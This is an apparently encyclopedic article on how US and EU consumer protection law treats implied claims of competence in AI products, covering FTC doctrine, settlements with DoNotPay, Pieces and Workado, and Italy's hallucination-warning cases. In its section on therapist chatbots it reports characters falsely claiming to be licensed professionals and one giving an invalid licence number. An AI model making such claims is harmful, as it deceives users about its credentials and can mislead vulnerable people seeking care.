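# Implied claims of competence in AI products under consumer protection law

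## How consumer law finds claims that were never stated

An implied claim is a factual message that consumers reasonably take from a product's wording, design or sales conduct without the seller stating it. In the United States and the European Union, a false implied claim can violate consumer protection law just as a false stated one can. Regulators, private plaintiffs and legislators have begun to apply this principle to AI products, especially chatbots, because chatbots answer questions on almost any subject in the same confident tone whether or not they are right. Nobody has yet settled whether this tone, alone or together with the advertising around it, legally counts as a claim that the answers are reliable.

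A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. When a user asks a question, the model calculates a probability for each fragment of a word that might come next, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers train the model further to make its answers helpful, and many products also let it search the web or run calculations, but it still produces the final text fragment by fragment. When the training text covers a fact many times, the likely continuation is usually true. For an obscure fact, such as the year a minor botanist died, the likeliest continuation may just be a year from about the right period, yet the answer can be worded as confidently as one giving a well-known date. False or invented content that a language model presents as fact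 is called a hallucination. Developers can train a model to decline such questions or to hedge, but a reader cannot tell whether a sentence is true from how fluent it is.

### The US test for deception

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) summarized decades of its decisions as a three-part test for deception. There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead; the consumers it is likely to mislead must be acting reasonably in the circumstances; and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The letter is not a statute, and two commissioners dissented from it, but courts apply it. The FTC (2016) restated the test almost unchanged in a policy on deceptively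 formatted advertisements.

To prove the first element, the FTC has to show only that the seller was likely to mislead customers. It does not have to prove that the seller actually misled anyone or intended to.

The reasonable consumer in the second element is an ordinary person, neither an expert nor unusually foolish. The FTC's stock example is Danish pastry. A few people may believe that it all comes from Denmark, but a baker in Ohio does not deceive them by selling it under that name. A material practice can still be deceptive if it misleads only a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings, one true and one false, the seller is liable for the false one. If the seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react.

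Sellers sometimes plead that nobody sensible believes advertising. In the FTC's *International Harvester Co* (1984), a decision about farm tractors, the commissioners closed off most of that defence. Reasonableness, they explained, concerns how people interpret a claim, and the FTC does not go on to ask whether they were wise to believe it. Consumers who read a promise to cure baldness as a promise to cure baldness have read it reasonably. (Vague or obviously exaggerated praise, which lawyers call puffery, escapes because the FTC presumes that ordinary consumers do not take it seriously.)

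The FTC often presumes the third element, materiality, though the seller may rebut the presumption. It presumes that express claims are material, as are implied claims the seller intended and claims about health, safety or a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose or how well it works. A claim can also be material if it affects only how people use a product they already have. The FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen, for example, over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. This matters for chatbots because their users may pay nothing and still act on what they read.

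### How the FTC reads an unstated claim

The FTC has little to interpret when a claim is express. When a claim is implied, the FTC looks at the net impression, which is the message of the whole advertisement, including its pictures, sounds and juxtapositions. An advertisement can make a claim without words. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a company deceives television viewers when it lets them think they are watching a real test that proves a product claim, but they are seeing an undisclosed mock-up.

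The FTC (1984) explained how it interprets advertisements in *Thompson Medical*, a case about a pain-relief cream called Aspercreme. In one commercial, a woman held two aspirin tablets and talked of putting the strong relief of aspirin right where it hurts. The tablets then vanished and a tube of Aspercreme replaced them. The cream contained no aspirin. Thompson argued that the commercial promised relief like aspirin's but made no claim about ingredients, which is a possible reading of the words. The commissioners replied that they look at how people understand advertisements in real life, and do not expect consumers to study the text for its most semantically correct meaning.

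The FTC first examines the advertisement itself. If it can conclude "with confidence" that the advertisement implies the claim, it needs no other evidence, though it must consider any that the advertiser offers. Otherwise, it will not find an implied claim without extrinsic evidence, which is evidence from outside the advertisement of how consumers understood it. The FTC gives the most weight to sound surveys of people who saw the advertisement. It also accepts dictionaries and established findings of market research, but gives little weight to expert opinion unsupported by research. Thompson offered a survey of 100 people over 45 with occasional arthritis symptoms, but the survey did not directly ask about ingredients, so the FTC learned nothing from it about aspirin.

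A federal appeals court reviewed this method in a case about Kraft's advertising for its cheese slices. Kraft used five ounces of milk to make each of its Singles and advertised this nationally from 1985 to 1987. In one commercial, a mother said that she would not skimp on her daughter, that Kraft had five ounces of milk per slice, and "so" the child's bones got the calcium they needed, while milk filled a glass to a five-ounce mark. Kraft did not mention that processing removes about 30% of the calcium. The FTC found two unstated claims: that a slice holds as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and that Singles hold more calcium than most imitation slices, which held about the same amount. It found both in the commercial itself, based on the word "so", the repeated five-ounce figure and the image of the glass filling with milk.

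Kraft argued that the FTC should have to produce consumer evidence whenever a claim is only implied. It pointed out that the commissioners were lawyers who watched the commercials with the complaint in front of them, and that courts generally require such evidence when one competitor sues another over advertising. It added that companies would replace factual advertising with vague feel-good spots if they could not predict which implied claims the FTC would find. Judge Flaum (1992), in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, rejected these arguments. He wrote that implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible, and that the FTC may rely on its own reasoned analysis for those that are reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement. He agreed that the scholarly literature made a compelling case for surveys as the normal practice, but considered that a question of policy.

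Kraft and the FTC also disagreed about what a survey of materiality should measure. In Kraft's own research, 71% of respondents called calcium an extremely or very important reason to buy Singles. In another Kraft survey, only 1.7% said they would stop buying them after learning that calcium was lost in processing. Kraft argued that only the second figure was relevant because it measured the effect of the actual discrepancy. Flaum sided with the FTC, partly because Kraft had kept running the advertisements after warnings from a television network, its own advertising agency and a consumer group. The same dispute could easily arise over a chatbot. Nearly everyone would call accuracy important, but the share of users who would behave differently if they knew the true error rate might be much smaller.

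Some implied claims are not clear enough for the FTC to identify without evidence beyond the ad itself. ECM BioFilms sold an additive for plastics and let manufacturers label their products "biodegradable" without saying how long they would take to decompose. The FTC concluded that the word alone implied complete breakdown in a landfill within about five years. In an online survey by the FTC's expert, which drew nearly 29,000 responses, the share of respondents who thought a plastic bottle would decompose within five years was 13% without the label and at least 44% with it. ECM's own expert surveyed 400 people by telephone and found that 23% expected anything biodegradable to decompose within five years.

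ECM argued that consumers with an unscientific idea of biodegradation were not reasonable. In *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Stranch (2017) answered that the public's impression decides the matter, whatever its scientific merit. She noted that her court had earlier declined to overturn the FTC where an advertisement misled 10% or 15% of buyers. On this reasoning, a user who wrongly believes that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database might still be a reasonable consumer.

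Implied claims can also come from the product itself. The FTC has accepted since the 1960s that a product's nature, appearance or intended use may create an impression that the seller must correct if it is false. But it has been wary of assuming what that impression is. In 1976 it dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its lawyers had no evidence that shoppers thought native Alaskans had made them, and the commissioners would not infer that belief from the goods alone. A claim supposedly implied by the way a chatbot writes looks closer to the Alaskan crafts than to the cheese commercial, so a regulator who alleged one would probably want a survey.

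### Evidence in advance, and the small print

The FTC can win a case without proving a claim false. It reasoned in 1983 that most advertisements making an objective claim also imply that the advertiser has grounds for it, so an advertiser without grounds is being deceptive on that point alone. Lawyers call these grounds substantiation. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011), FTC policy requires a company to have its evidence before it publishes the claim, and if the advertisement conveys that a certain amount or type of evidence exists, the company must have it. For health and safety claims, the FTC asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence".

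The evidence has to support the claim consumers understood, which may be broader than the one the company intended. ECM had laboratory results, including one test in which plastic with its additive broke down by 49% over 900 days, against about 0.1% for ordinary plastic. That result does not show that a bottle will break down completely in a landfill within five years. By the same logic, a high score on a mathematics benchmark would do little to support an implied claim that a chatbot's medical answers are sound.

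Companies often try to correct a misleading impression by adding a qualification to the advertisement. The FTC accepts one only if it is clear and conspicuous, meaning that consumers can notice, read and understand it given how they actually look at advertisements. Many people read only the headline. In March 1987 Kraft added a line of small type disclosing that a slice has 70% of the calcium of five ounces of milk. The line was accurate, but the administrative judge who first heard the case found it too confusing and inconspicuous to correct the impression the pictures gave. A routine disclaimer also fails if the seller immediately undercuts it. The maker of Listerine, for example, conceded that its mouthwash did not absolutely prevent colds but then promised fewer of them. A seller who uses deception to get a customer's attention may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth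 before paying.

Qualifications can still correct a misleading impression. The FTC has accepted fine print for a point of minor relevance, and it cleared a contest advertisement with a possibly misleading headline because nobody could enter without reading the text below. When it ruled that no added wording could stop the slogan "Instant Tax Refund" from misleading people, an appeals court reversed the ruling. The same questions of prominence and wording apply to notices in chatbot windows that answers may contain mistakes.

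### When silence deceives, and when it is only unfair

The tractor case is the FTC's fullest discussion of sellers who fail to disclose information. A half-truth is an easier case, as with the tonic Geritol. Its makers advertised it as a remedy for tiredness without mentioning that most tiredness is not caused by a lack of the vitamins and iron it supplied.

Silence alone can mislead if the circumstances give it a meaning. Offering goods for sale implies that the goods are reasonably fit for their intended use. The commissioners imagined a new economy car with a top speed of 35 miles per hour. Buyers presumably assume that any car can reach at least 55 and judge the price accordingly, so the seller would have to disclose the limit or be guilty of deception.

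They distinguished this from a pure omission, where the seller has said nothing on a subject and nothing in the situation gives the silence meaning. Consumers may still hold a false belief, but the FTC does not call that deception, because people can be wrong about countless things, and a seller who had to correct them all would fill every advertisement with disclaimers.

If the operator of an International Harvester petrol tractor opened the fuel cap while the engine was hot or running, petrol could erupt from the tank and catch fire. The company knew of a pattern of accidents by 1955 but did not give its customers a complete warning until 1980. The commissioners nevertheless held that its silence had implied nothing false, because the risk was so small that the tractors were still fit for normal use. Of the roughly 1.3 million petrol tractors the company had built, twelve were known to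 have injured someone in this way over more than forty years, a rate below 0.001%.

For a chatbot, the equivalent argument would depend on what people ordinarily use it for and how often it fails at those uses. Hallucinations are far more common than exploding fuel tanks, though most are much less serious. Buyers assume some minimum accuracy, as they assume a car can reach a certain speed, but nobody has established what that minimum is.

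Harvester still lost, under the other half of Section 5. A practice is unfair if it passes a separate three-part test, which Congress later wrote into the statute:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

One person had died and eleven had suffered burns. The eventual warning campaign, including a letter to some 630,000 customers, cost about $2.8 million, which the commissioners thought modest compared with the injuries. It was harder to decide whether farmers could reasonably have avoided the injuries, because the operating manuals had long told them to leave the cap alone. The commissioners decided that knowing the rule was not enough, because farmers did not know it was there to prevent a fountain of burning petrol and so could not see how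 important it was to follow. Unfairness thus covers omissions that deception does not, but the FTC has to weigh costs against benefits to establish it.

### The European test

EU law starts from a broader prohibition. The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (Directive 2005/29/EC, 2005) sets common rules that each member state writes into its national law. It covers anything a trader does, says or leaves out in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, whether before, during or after the sale. The EU has since amended the definition of a product to explicitly include digital services and digital content, which covers chatbots.

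Article 5 bans unfair practices in general. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence, roughly the skill and care that consumers may expect from an honest trader in that field, and if it also materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour or is likely to do so. Misleading practices are the most common kind, and two other articles define them.

Article 6 covers misleading actions. A practice can mislead by giving false information, or through an overall presentation that is likely to deceive the average consumer even though every fact in it is correct. The deception must concern a listed subject, such as a product's benefits, its risks, its fitness for purpose or the results to be expected from its use. The last of these comes close to describing what a confident answer might lead a user to assume. Article 7 covers misleading omissions, where a trader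 leaves out or hides material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or provides it unclearly or too late. Under both articles, the practice must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a "transactional decision", such as buying, paying for or keeping a product, that they would not otherwise have made.

In EU law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. According to the directive's preamble, this "is not a statistical test", and national judges and authorities use their own judgement to decide how such a person would typically react. As in the United States, they judge a practice aimed at a particular group from the viewpoint of that group's average member.

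Apart from the EU's special rules on nutrition claims, an authority would probably begin with Article 6 if Kraft ran its commercial in an EU country today. Five ounces of milk do go into each slice, but the pouring milk and the talk of bones could still deceive the average consumer about the slice's composition and benefits. The authority might also argue under Article 7 that shoppers needed to know about the lost calcium, which Kraft first left out and then disclosed in small type. Kraft's best reply would be that a circumspect shopper reads small type, but even that shopper would have been unlikely to guess at the loss before Kraft disclosed it.

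Under Article 12, courts and authorities can then require the trader to prove that its factual claims are accurate, where the circumstances make that appropriate. If the trader provides no evidence, or too little, they may treat the claim as inaccurate. Kraft would have had no evidence to provide, since its own figures showed the calcium at 70%.

### Who must prove what

In the United States, the FTC must show that the advertisement conveyed the claim, that the claim was false or lacked support, and that it was material. The FTC can read the advertisement for itself to determine what it conveyed, and presumptions make materiality easier to show. The advertiser must have its evidence before it makes the claim. The directive leaves the burden of proof to national law. Article 12 applies once proceedings have begun and concerns only the accuracy of a claim. Somebody must first persuade the court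 that the trader made the claim, which is usually the main point of dispute when the claim is implied.

American lawyers can use surveys to settle disputes over what an ad implies. A sound survey in which a fifth of consumers take away a false message may be enough for the FTC to find that the ad conveys it. A European judge has to consider how a typical consumer would understand the ad, and could conclude from the same survey that this consumer would understand it correctly.

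A seller's silence is easier for a European regulator to challenge, because the regulator can start from what the average consumer needed to know. The FTC must show that the silence conveyed something, or else carry out the full cost-benefit analysis required for an unfairness claim. The FTC can more easily show that a false impression mattered, because almost any effect on how people use a product is enough. Following a chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine would count. A European authority would have to link the false impression to a choice about the product itself, such as whether to subscribe to the chatbot or keep paying for it.

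## DoNotPay, Pieces and Workado: US settlements over stated AI performance

Most American cases about AI advertising have concerned written performance claims, such as a job title for the software or a percentage of correct results, and nearly all ended in settlements. In an FTC settlement, the company signs a consent agreement, the commissioners invite public comments for 30 days, and they then issue a complaint and a binding order together. No judge hears evidence, and the company usually neither admits nor denies the charges. The complaint's factual claims remain allegations, although the FTC normally attaches copies of the advertisements.

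### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for a chatbot service that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It advertised that they could sue anyone at the press of a button, and promised them contracts tailored to their needs and an "ironclad" demand letter to send before going to court. Its website credited the Los Angeles Times with saying that the robot lawyer's abilities were astonishingly similar to those of human lawyers. The line came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where the newspaper lets young people post their writing.

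According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), a subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase about the incident. The chatbot then asked for any further questions or concerns, but whatever the subscriber wrote, it replied with a note about updating personal details in the settings menu. The subscriber received half a page containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that failing to settle could be expensive.

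DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality or accuracy of the documents and advice that most of its legal features produced, and the company had not hired a lawyer to do so. The service ran partly on OpenAI's ChatGPT, and none of its components had been trained on a comprehensive, current collection of American law.

The FTC treated DoNotPay's slogan "robot lawyer" as a set of factual claims, though a company might argue that nobody takes it literally. It alleged that DoNotPay had represented, "expressly or by implication", that its technology operated like a human lawyer by applying the law to each subscriber's situation, using legal expertise to avoid problems such as missed filing deadlines, and finding legal violations on business websites. The rest of DoNotPay's advertising supported that reading. It told visitors that drafting a contract takes legal knowledge and that lawyers are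 expensive, then offered its chatbot as the solution.

The FTC charged that these claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Because lack of substantiation is enough by itself, the FTC did not have to measure how often the chatbot's legal work was wrong. It mentioned subscribers' complaints about unusable documents but gave no error rate. It separately charged DoNotPay with falsely claiming that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, and that a membership included certain documents that were in fact unavailable.

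DoNotPay had also been warned. The State Bar of California was investigating it for practising law without a licence, and in January 2022 the company's chief executive promised the Bar that it would stop using the phrase "robot lawyer". The FTC found that DoNotPay was still using the phrase in 2023. In the Kraft case, the court had treated the fact that Kraft kept making a claim after warnings as a sign that the claim helped to sell the product, and the FTC could have made the same argument here.

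The FTC's final order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to email everyone who first subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, the company may not claim or imply that its service operates like a human lawyer unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The same rule applies to any claim about how well its online professional services perform, a category the FTC defined to include accounting, translation and medicine.

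The order does much less to control the product. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to make DoNotPay warn users clearly that its legal advice might be inaccurate. Another group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked for compulsory audits. The FTC refused both requests, saying that a ban on unsupported claims addressed the conduct it had charged. It also described the customer email as a notice about the limitations of the legal features. But the prescribed text says only that the FTC considers some of the advertising false and unsupported, that DoNotPay neither admits nor denies this, and that the advertising will change. The order itself would allow DoNotPay to offer untested legal advice without a warning, provided it did not claim or imply that the advice was good.

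In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) welcomed the DoNotPay case because it held AI companies to the same standards of honest business as every other industry. He insisted that the case did not regulate AI as such, which Congress had given the FTC no power to do. He also doubted that the public would gain from aggressive enforcement of lawyers' monopoly against a company that honestly advertised a system that could do less than a lawyer. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025.

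### Pieces and the hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' records for doctors and nurses. A summary that invents an allergy or a diagnosis could affect a patient's treatment, so Pieces advertised that its software seldom made serious mistakes.

A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations found divided by the number of outputs checked. The person calculating it has to decide what counts as a hallucination, how serious it must be to be counted, and whether to divide by summaries or by sentences. A buyer who sees only the final percentage doesn't know what that person decided or how they looked for errors. General-purpose software for detecting hallucinations fails on clinical text, according to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), a paper on AI therapy, so an automated count could be far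 too low.

Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%, a rate it guaranteed in its contracts. It did not define "severe". It compared this rate with studies that found serious factual errors in up to 10% of patient records, but did not say whether those studies counted errors the same way.

Pieces later gave much lower figures, putting its rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones below one in 100,000, which is the same threshold, Healthcare Dive reported. In a million summaries, the 2023 figure allows for up to 1,000 severe hallucinations and the later one for up to ten.

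Research on similar software shows that error rates depend heavily on how errors are counted. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences of AI-written medical text. If such errors fell at random, about a quarter of 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one. This does not prove Pieces wrong, because Asgari and colleagues tested different software and counted minor errors as well as severe ones. But a hospital that saw only the "less than 0.001%" figure might not realise that the rate for errors of every kind could be thousands of times higher.

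Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024, after his office investigated the company under the state's deceptive trade practices law. The office concluded that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the software's accuracy and safety, though it published no error rate of its own. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also objected that the industry had no agreed way to classify the risk of hallucinations. That may explain why Pieces invented its own categories, but the lack of a shared standard also increased hospitals' need for the company's definitions.

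Pieces paid nothing. It signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise to the attorney general, which runs for five years. If it advertises a performance figure, it must clearly explain what the figure means and how it calculated it, or else have an independent auditor check the product's performance. It must also give hospitals documentation that covers:

- the kinds of data and models it used to train the software;
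- what the software is for, and the training that staff need to use it properly;
- known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, including the risk that a wrong output injures a patient;
- misuses that make errors more likely, and how users can watch for inaccurate results.

Texas thus obtained the kind of disclosure the FTC declined to require from DoNotPay. The duties also go beyond the original complaint about two numbers, because Pieces must describe the software's limitations even if it never advertises an error rate again.

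### Workado's 98 per cent

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Marketers could use it to find sentences that sounded machine-made and rewrite them. The company advertised that the tool was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems, and that its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Workado offered a limited free version and, for about a year, sold unlimited use for $49 a month.

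The 98.3% was a real test result, but only for academic text. As the FTC explained in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), students in Norway, not Workado, had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic prose. They trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT, and put it online for anyone to use. It scored 98.3% on academic text and much worse on other text, and the students published both results. Workado advertised the academic score to people who mostly wanted to check marketing copy, and ran no tests of its own on that kind of text.

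The best accuracy the students measured on a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%. The model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written pieces. The first figure covers both kinds of text, while the second covers only AI-written text. If both come from the same test and half the pieces were AI-written, then out of every 1,000 pieces the model would catch 266 of the 500 AI-written ones and miss 234. It would wrongly flag only about 21 of the 500 human-written ones.

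The tool was therefore bad at catching AI text but much better at recognising human writing. The FTC's comparison with a coin toss was fair for a marketer who wanted to know whether AI-written copy would be detected, but it would not be fair to the tool as a whole, because a coin would also wrongly flag half of the human writers. In announcing the case, the FTC gave the tool's "accuracy rate" on general text as 53%. By the definition in the FTC's own complaint, the accuracy was up to 74.5%, which is still far below 98.3%.

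The final order of August 2025 required Workado to email its subscribers about the settlement but not to pay anything. The company may make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence each time it makes them. The FTC specified that this evidence must be timely, which matters because test results from last year's chatbots may be a poor guide to how a detector performs on text from this year's. Workado had apparently not considered whether its test data suited the ways it expected customers to use the tool, and it must now keep records showing why they do.

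In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the FTC said that Workado would also have to post a description of its evidence on its web pages within a day of making a claim. It is unclear what happened to this duty, because the final order omits it but still refers, in one definition, to a provision on public statements. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to make Workado publish its detectors' effectiveness online and submit the detectors to independent testing. The FTC declined, saying that the existing terms were sufficient.

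Of the three settlements, Workado's has the clearest lesson for companies that sell chatbots. These companies often advertise benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test questions). The FTC's reasoning would apply if a company presented a genuine exam score as evidence that its chatbot gives reliable everyday advice.

### Other cases, and the order the FTC withdrew

The FTC has applied the same approach to other products. In November 2024 it settled with Evolv, which had claimed that its AI scanners detected weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. The settlement required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts. A week later the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without adequate evidence. In May 2026, the FTC announced settlements with Cox Media Group and two smaller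 marketing firms over an AI service that supposedly chose advertisements by listening to people's conversations through their smart devices; Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other firms $25,000 each, according to PPC Land.

The FTC's case against Rytr went beyond what the company had said about its own product, and the agency later reversed its position. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews from a few words of instruction. The FTC alleged in 2024 that these reviews contained specific details the user had never supplied, so anyone who posted them would probably deceive readers. It published the proposed terms in *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) and made the order final that December. Ferguson and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, had dissented.

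In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set aside the Rytr order, concluding that the complaint had not properly alleged a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Four months earlier, under the same chairman, it had issued its final order against Workado. The two decisions are consistent if one accepts Ferguson's distinction between punishing a company for false advertising and punishing it for what customers might do with its tool. A complaint about a chatbot's own wrong answers would not fit clearly into either category. Like the Rytr complaint, it would concern text that the product generates, but the people whom the text might deceive would be the company's own customers.

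### Chatbots presented as doctors and therapists

Someone who introduces herself as a licensed therapist implies that she has trained, that a state has approved her, and that patients can complain to somebody if she does harm. Patients usually cannot judge her skill directly, so they rely on the licence. A chatbot that calls itself a licensed therapist benefits from the same trust, but its claim to hold a licence is false, however good its advice is.

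California passed AB 489 in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026. The state already reserved certain professional titles and letters, such as "M.D.", for people with the right licence. AB 489 lets the health licensing boards enforce these rules against companies that develop or deploy an AI system that uses these terms. It also bans any term or phrase implying that a licensed human professional is providing the system's advice. Each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation.

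The law applies to an AI system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, so a company could break it through what its chatbot writes in a conversation, even if the company's website never mentions doctors. Unlike the FTC in a deception case, a licensing board does not have to prove materiality, but it must point to a term, letter or phrase. "As your doctor, I recommend" would almost certainly qualify. "In my clinical experience" probably would too, because it implies that a practitioner is speaking. The law probably would not cover a direct, confident answer about a medicine's dose that doesn't mention who is giving it.

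Most complaints about chatbots in these roles have concerned services where users design characters for other people to talk to. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC, state attorneys general and licensing boards to investigate Character.AI and Meta over characters that presented themselves as therapists, some of which claimed to hold licences. In August 2025 Paxton opened an investigation into whether the two companies had misleadingly marketed their chatbots as mental health tools. The following month the FTC ordered Character.AI, Meta and five other companies to provide information for a study of companion chatbots, without accusing them of wrongdoing.

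Private lawsuits have not produced a ruling on the point either. Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in 2024 after her teenage son's death, alleging among other things that one of its characters had posed as a licensed psychotherapist. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company, alleging that a character had told a state investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist and had given an invalid licence number. The state relied on its law against practising medicine without a licence and asked a court to order the company to stop. Character.AI responded that its characters are fictional and that it tells users so.

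A deception case over a user-made character raises a difficulty that was absent with DoNotPay, which wrote its own advertisements. On Character.AI, a user might write "licensed therapist" in a character's description, and the company's model might then generate a false licence number. The company could argue that the claim was the user's, or that a reasonable consumer would recognise it as fiction. A regulator would probably reply that the company runs the model and earns money from the conversation. That reply is stronger for the licence number, which no user wrote, than for the description.

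### How far the settlements reach

The FTC's consent orders bind only the companies that signed them and those acting with them. Courts need not follow them as precedent, and no judge has tested the FTC's view that "robot lawyer" amounts to a list of factual claims. The FTC can seek civil penalties from other companies that knowingly engage in a practice it has condemned in a contested order, but the FTC Act excludes consent orders from this rule. Other sellers can still learn from the consent orders what the FTC is likely to challenge.

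In the three main settlements, regulators could point to the company's own marketing. The FTC had to interpret DoNotPay's phrase "robot lawyer", but it could draw on the many explicit promises that accompanied the phrase. Pieces and Workado had published performance figures. A company that advertises its chatbot as an expert adviser, or quotes an accuracy rate from unrepresentative tests, faces a similar risk.

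None of the three companies faced a charge that its software's output was a deceptive claim. DoNotPay's half-page letters helped to show that its advertising was false, but the FTC did not allege that their resemblance to legal letters implied they were legally sound. Workado's tool marked suspicious sentences in red and told users that those sentences were more likely to be AI-generated. The FTC described these assessments, which were often wrong, in detail, but challenged only the accuracy percentage that Workado advertised.

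The disputes over therapist characters come closer to treating a conversation as the source of a claim, but there too the chatbot made a specific false statement about itself. A chatbot that only answers a medical or legal question, without a title or a published score, has made no such statement. A regulator bringing a deception case against its maker based on the answers alone would first have to show that users take the answers to imply something about how reliable they are. The settlements offer little help in showing this, though the FTC returned to the question of what AI companies promise their users in a 2026 proposal.

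## Italy's cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI over hallucination warnings

In 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), opened three cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and the Turkish company behind NOVA AI. It suspected that they had not warned users clearly enough about hallucinations, and that this might be an unfair commercial practice under the Italian Consumer Code, which implements the EU directive on such practices. AGCM's press release on the outcome, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), lists binding commitments from all three companies and no finding of infringement.

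### What DeepSeek's users saw

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers its chatbot for free. Italians could use the web version from November 2023. The company launched a phone app in January 2025 and withdrew it from Italian app stores about two weeks later. It told AGCM (2025) that it did not advertise in Italy, apart from posting news on its X, Discord and LinkedIn accounts. AGCM examined DeepSeek's own screens because it had no slogan like "robot lawyer" to interpret.

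In March 2025 AGCM officials recorded that the chat window had only one warning, "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the user wrote and received answers in Italian. The home, registration and login pages did not mention hallucinations.

DeepSeek warned much more frankly in its terms of use that outputs might contain errors or omissions and "should not be the basis for your further actions or inactions". But users could reach the terms only by scrolling to the bottom of the home page and clicking a link, and the terms were also in English.

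In its *Comunicazione di avvio del procedimento* (2025), which opened the case, AGCM considered the line in the chat window too generic to tell an average consumer, clearly and immediately, that an answer might be wrong or invented. "AI-generated" describes where a text came from, and "for reference only" is vague. The terms of use did not solve the problem, because users did not have to open them before using the service. An American judge had criticized Kraft's small type for similar reasons.

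DeepSeek replied that it had informed its users adequately. It pointed to the line in the chat window and to a second English notice, which it said appeared inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. That notice also used the phrase "for reference only", so it did not resolve AGCM's objection to the wording.

### Why using a free chatbot counts as a commercial decision

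EU law prohibits a misleading omission only if it is likely to affect a consumer's decision about a product. The Italian code calls this a "commercial decision", and AGCM had to explain how somebody who pays nothing can make one. It reasoned that a person who uses DeepSeek has chosen it over its competitors, and that this choice counts as a commercial decision. Without a proper warning that the chatbot may give false or invented information, AGCM argued, people would choose DeepSeek in the mistaken belief that they could fully rely on its answers.

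This supposed belief is the closest AGCM came to alleging an implied claim. AGCM assumed that a chatbot offered without a clear warning seems reliable, but cited no survey showing that Italian users thought so. The FTC dismissed its case about Alaskan crafts for lack of such evidence, but a European authority may judge for itself what the average consumer would think. DeepSeek could have responded with a survey if it had fought the case to the end.

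AGCM relied on Italian case law to address whether consumer protection depends on payment. In a 2019 case about the collection of used clothing, the administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, held that the law protects a consumer's decision even without a sale or a direct relationship between the two sides. In another ruling that year, the court considered it irrelevant that a service was free, because the provider was still using its website to attract consumers. According to *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, AGCM took the same position on NOVA AI, which has free and paid versions.

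The comparison with competitors is a weaker part of the argument. Other chatbots hallucinate too, so a clear warning might not have led any users to switch from DeepSeek to a rival. It might instead have led some people to avoid chatbots for certain questions, or to check what they read. When AGCM closed the case, it described its aim more broadly, as enabling consumers to choose whether, when and how to use the service. A court could accept that all of these are decisions about a product, but it might hesitate to count something as small as checking an answer.

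AGCM also mentioned the decisions people make about their health, money or legal position if they trust a wrong answer. Hallucinations probably do the most harm in these decisions. However, AGCM treated them as a further effect of the missing warning and based its case on the decision to use DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek's defence and its commitments

In its defence, DeepSeek mainly argued that AI companies can reduce hallucinations but none has found a way to eliminate them. It said it was meeting its duty of care by improving its training data, drawing on several datasets, and using retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers.

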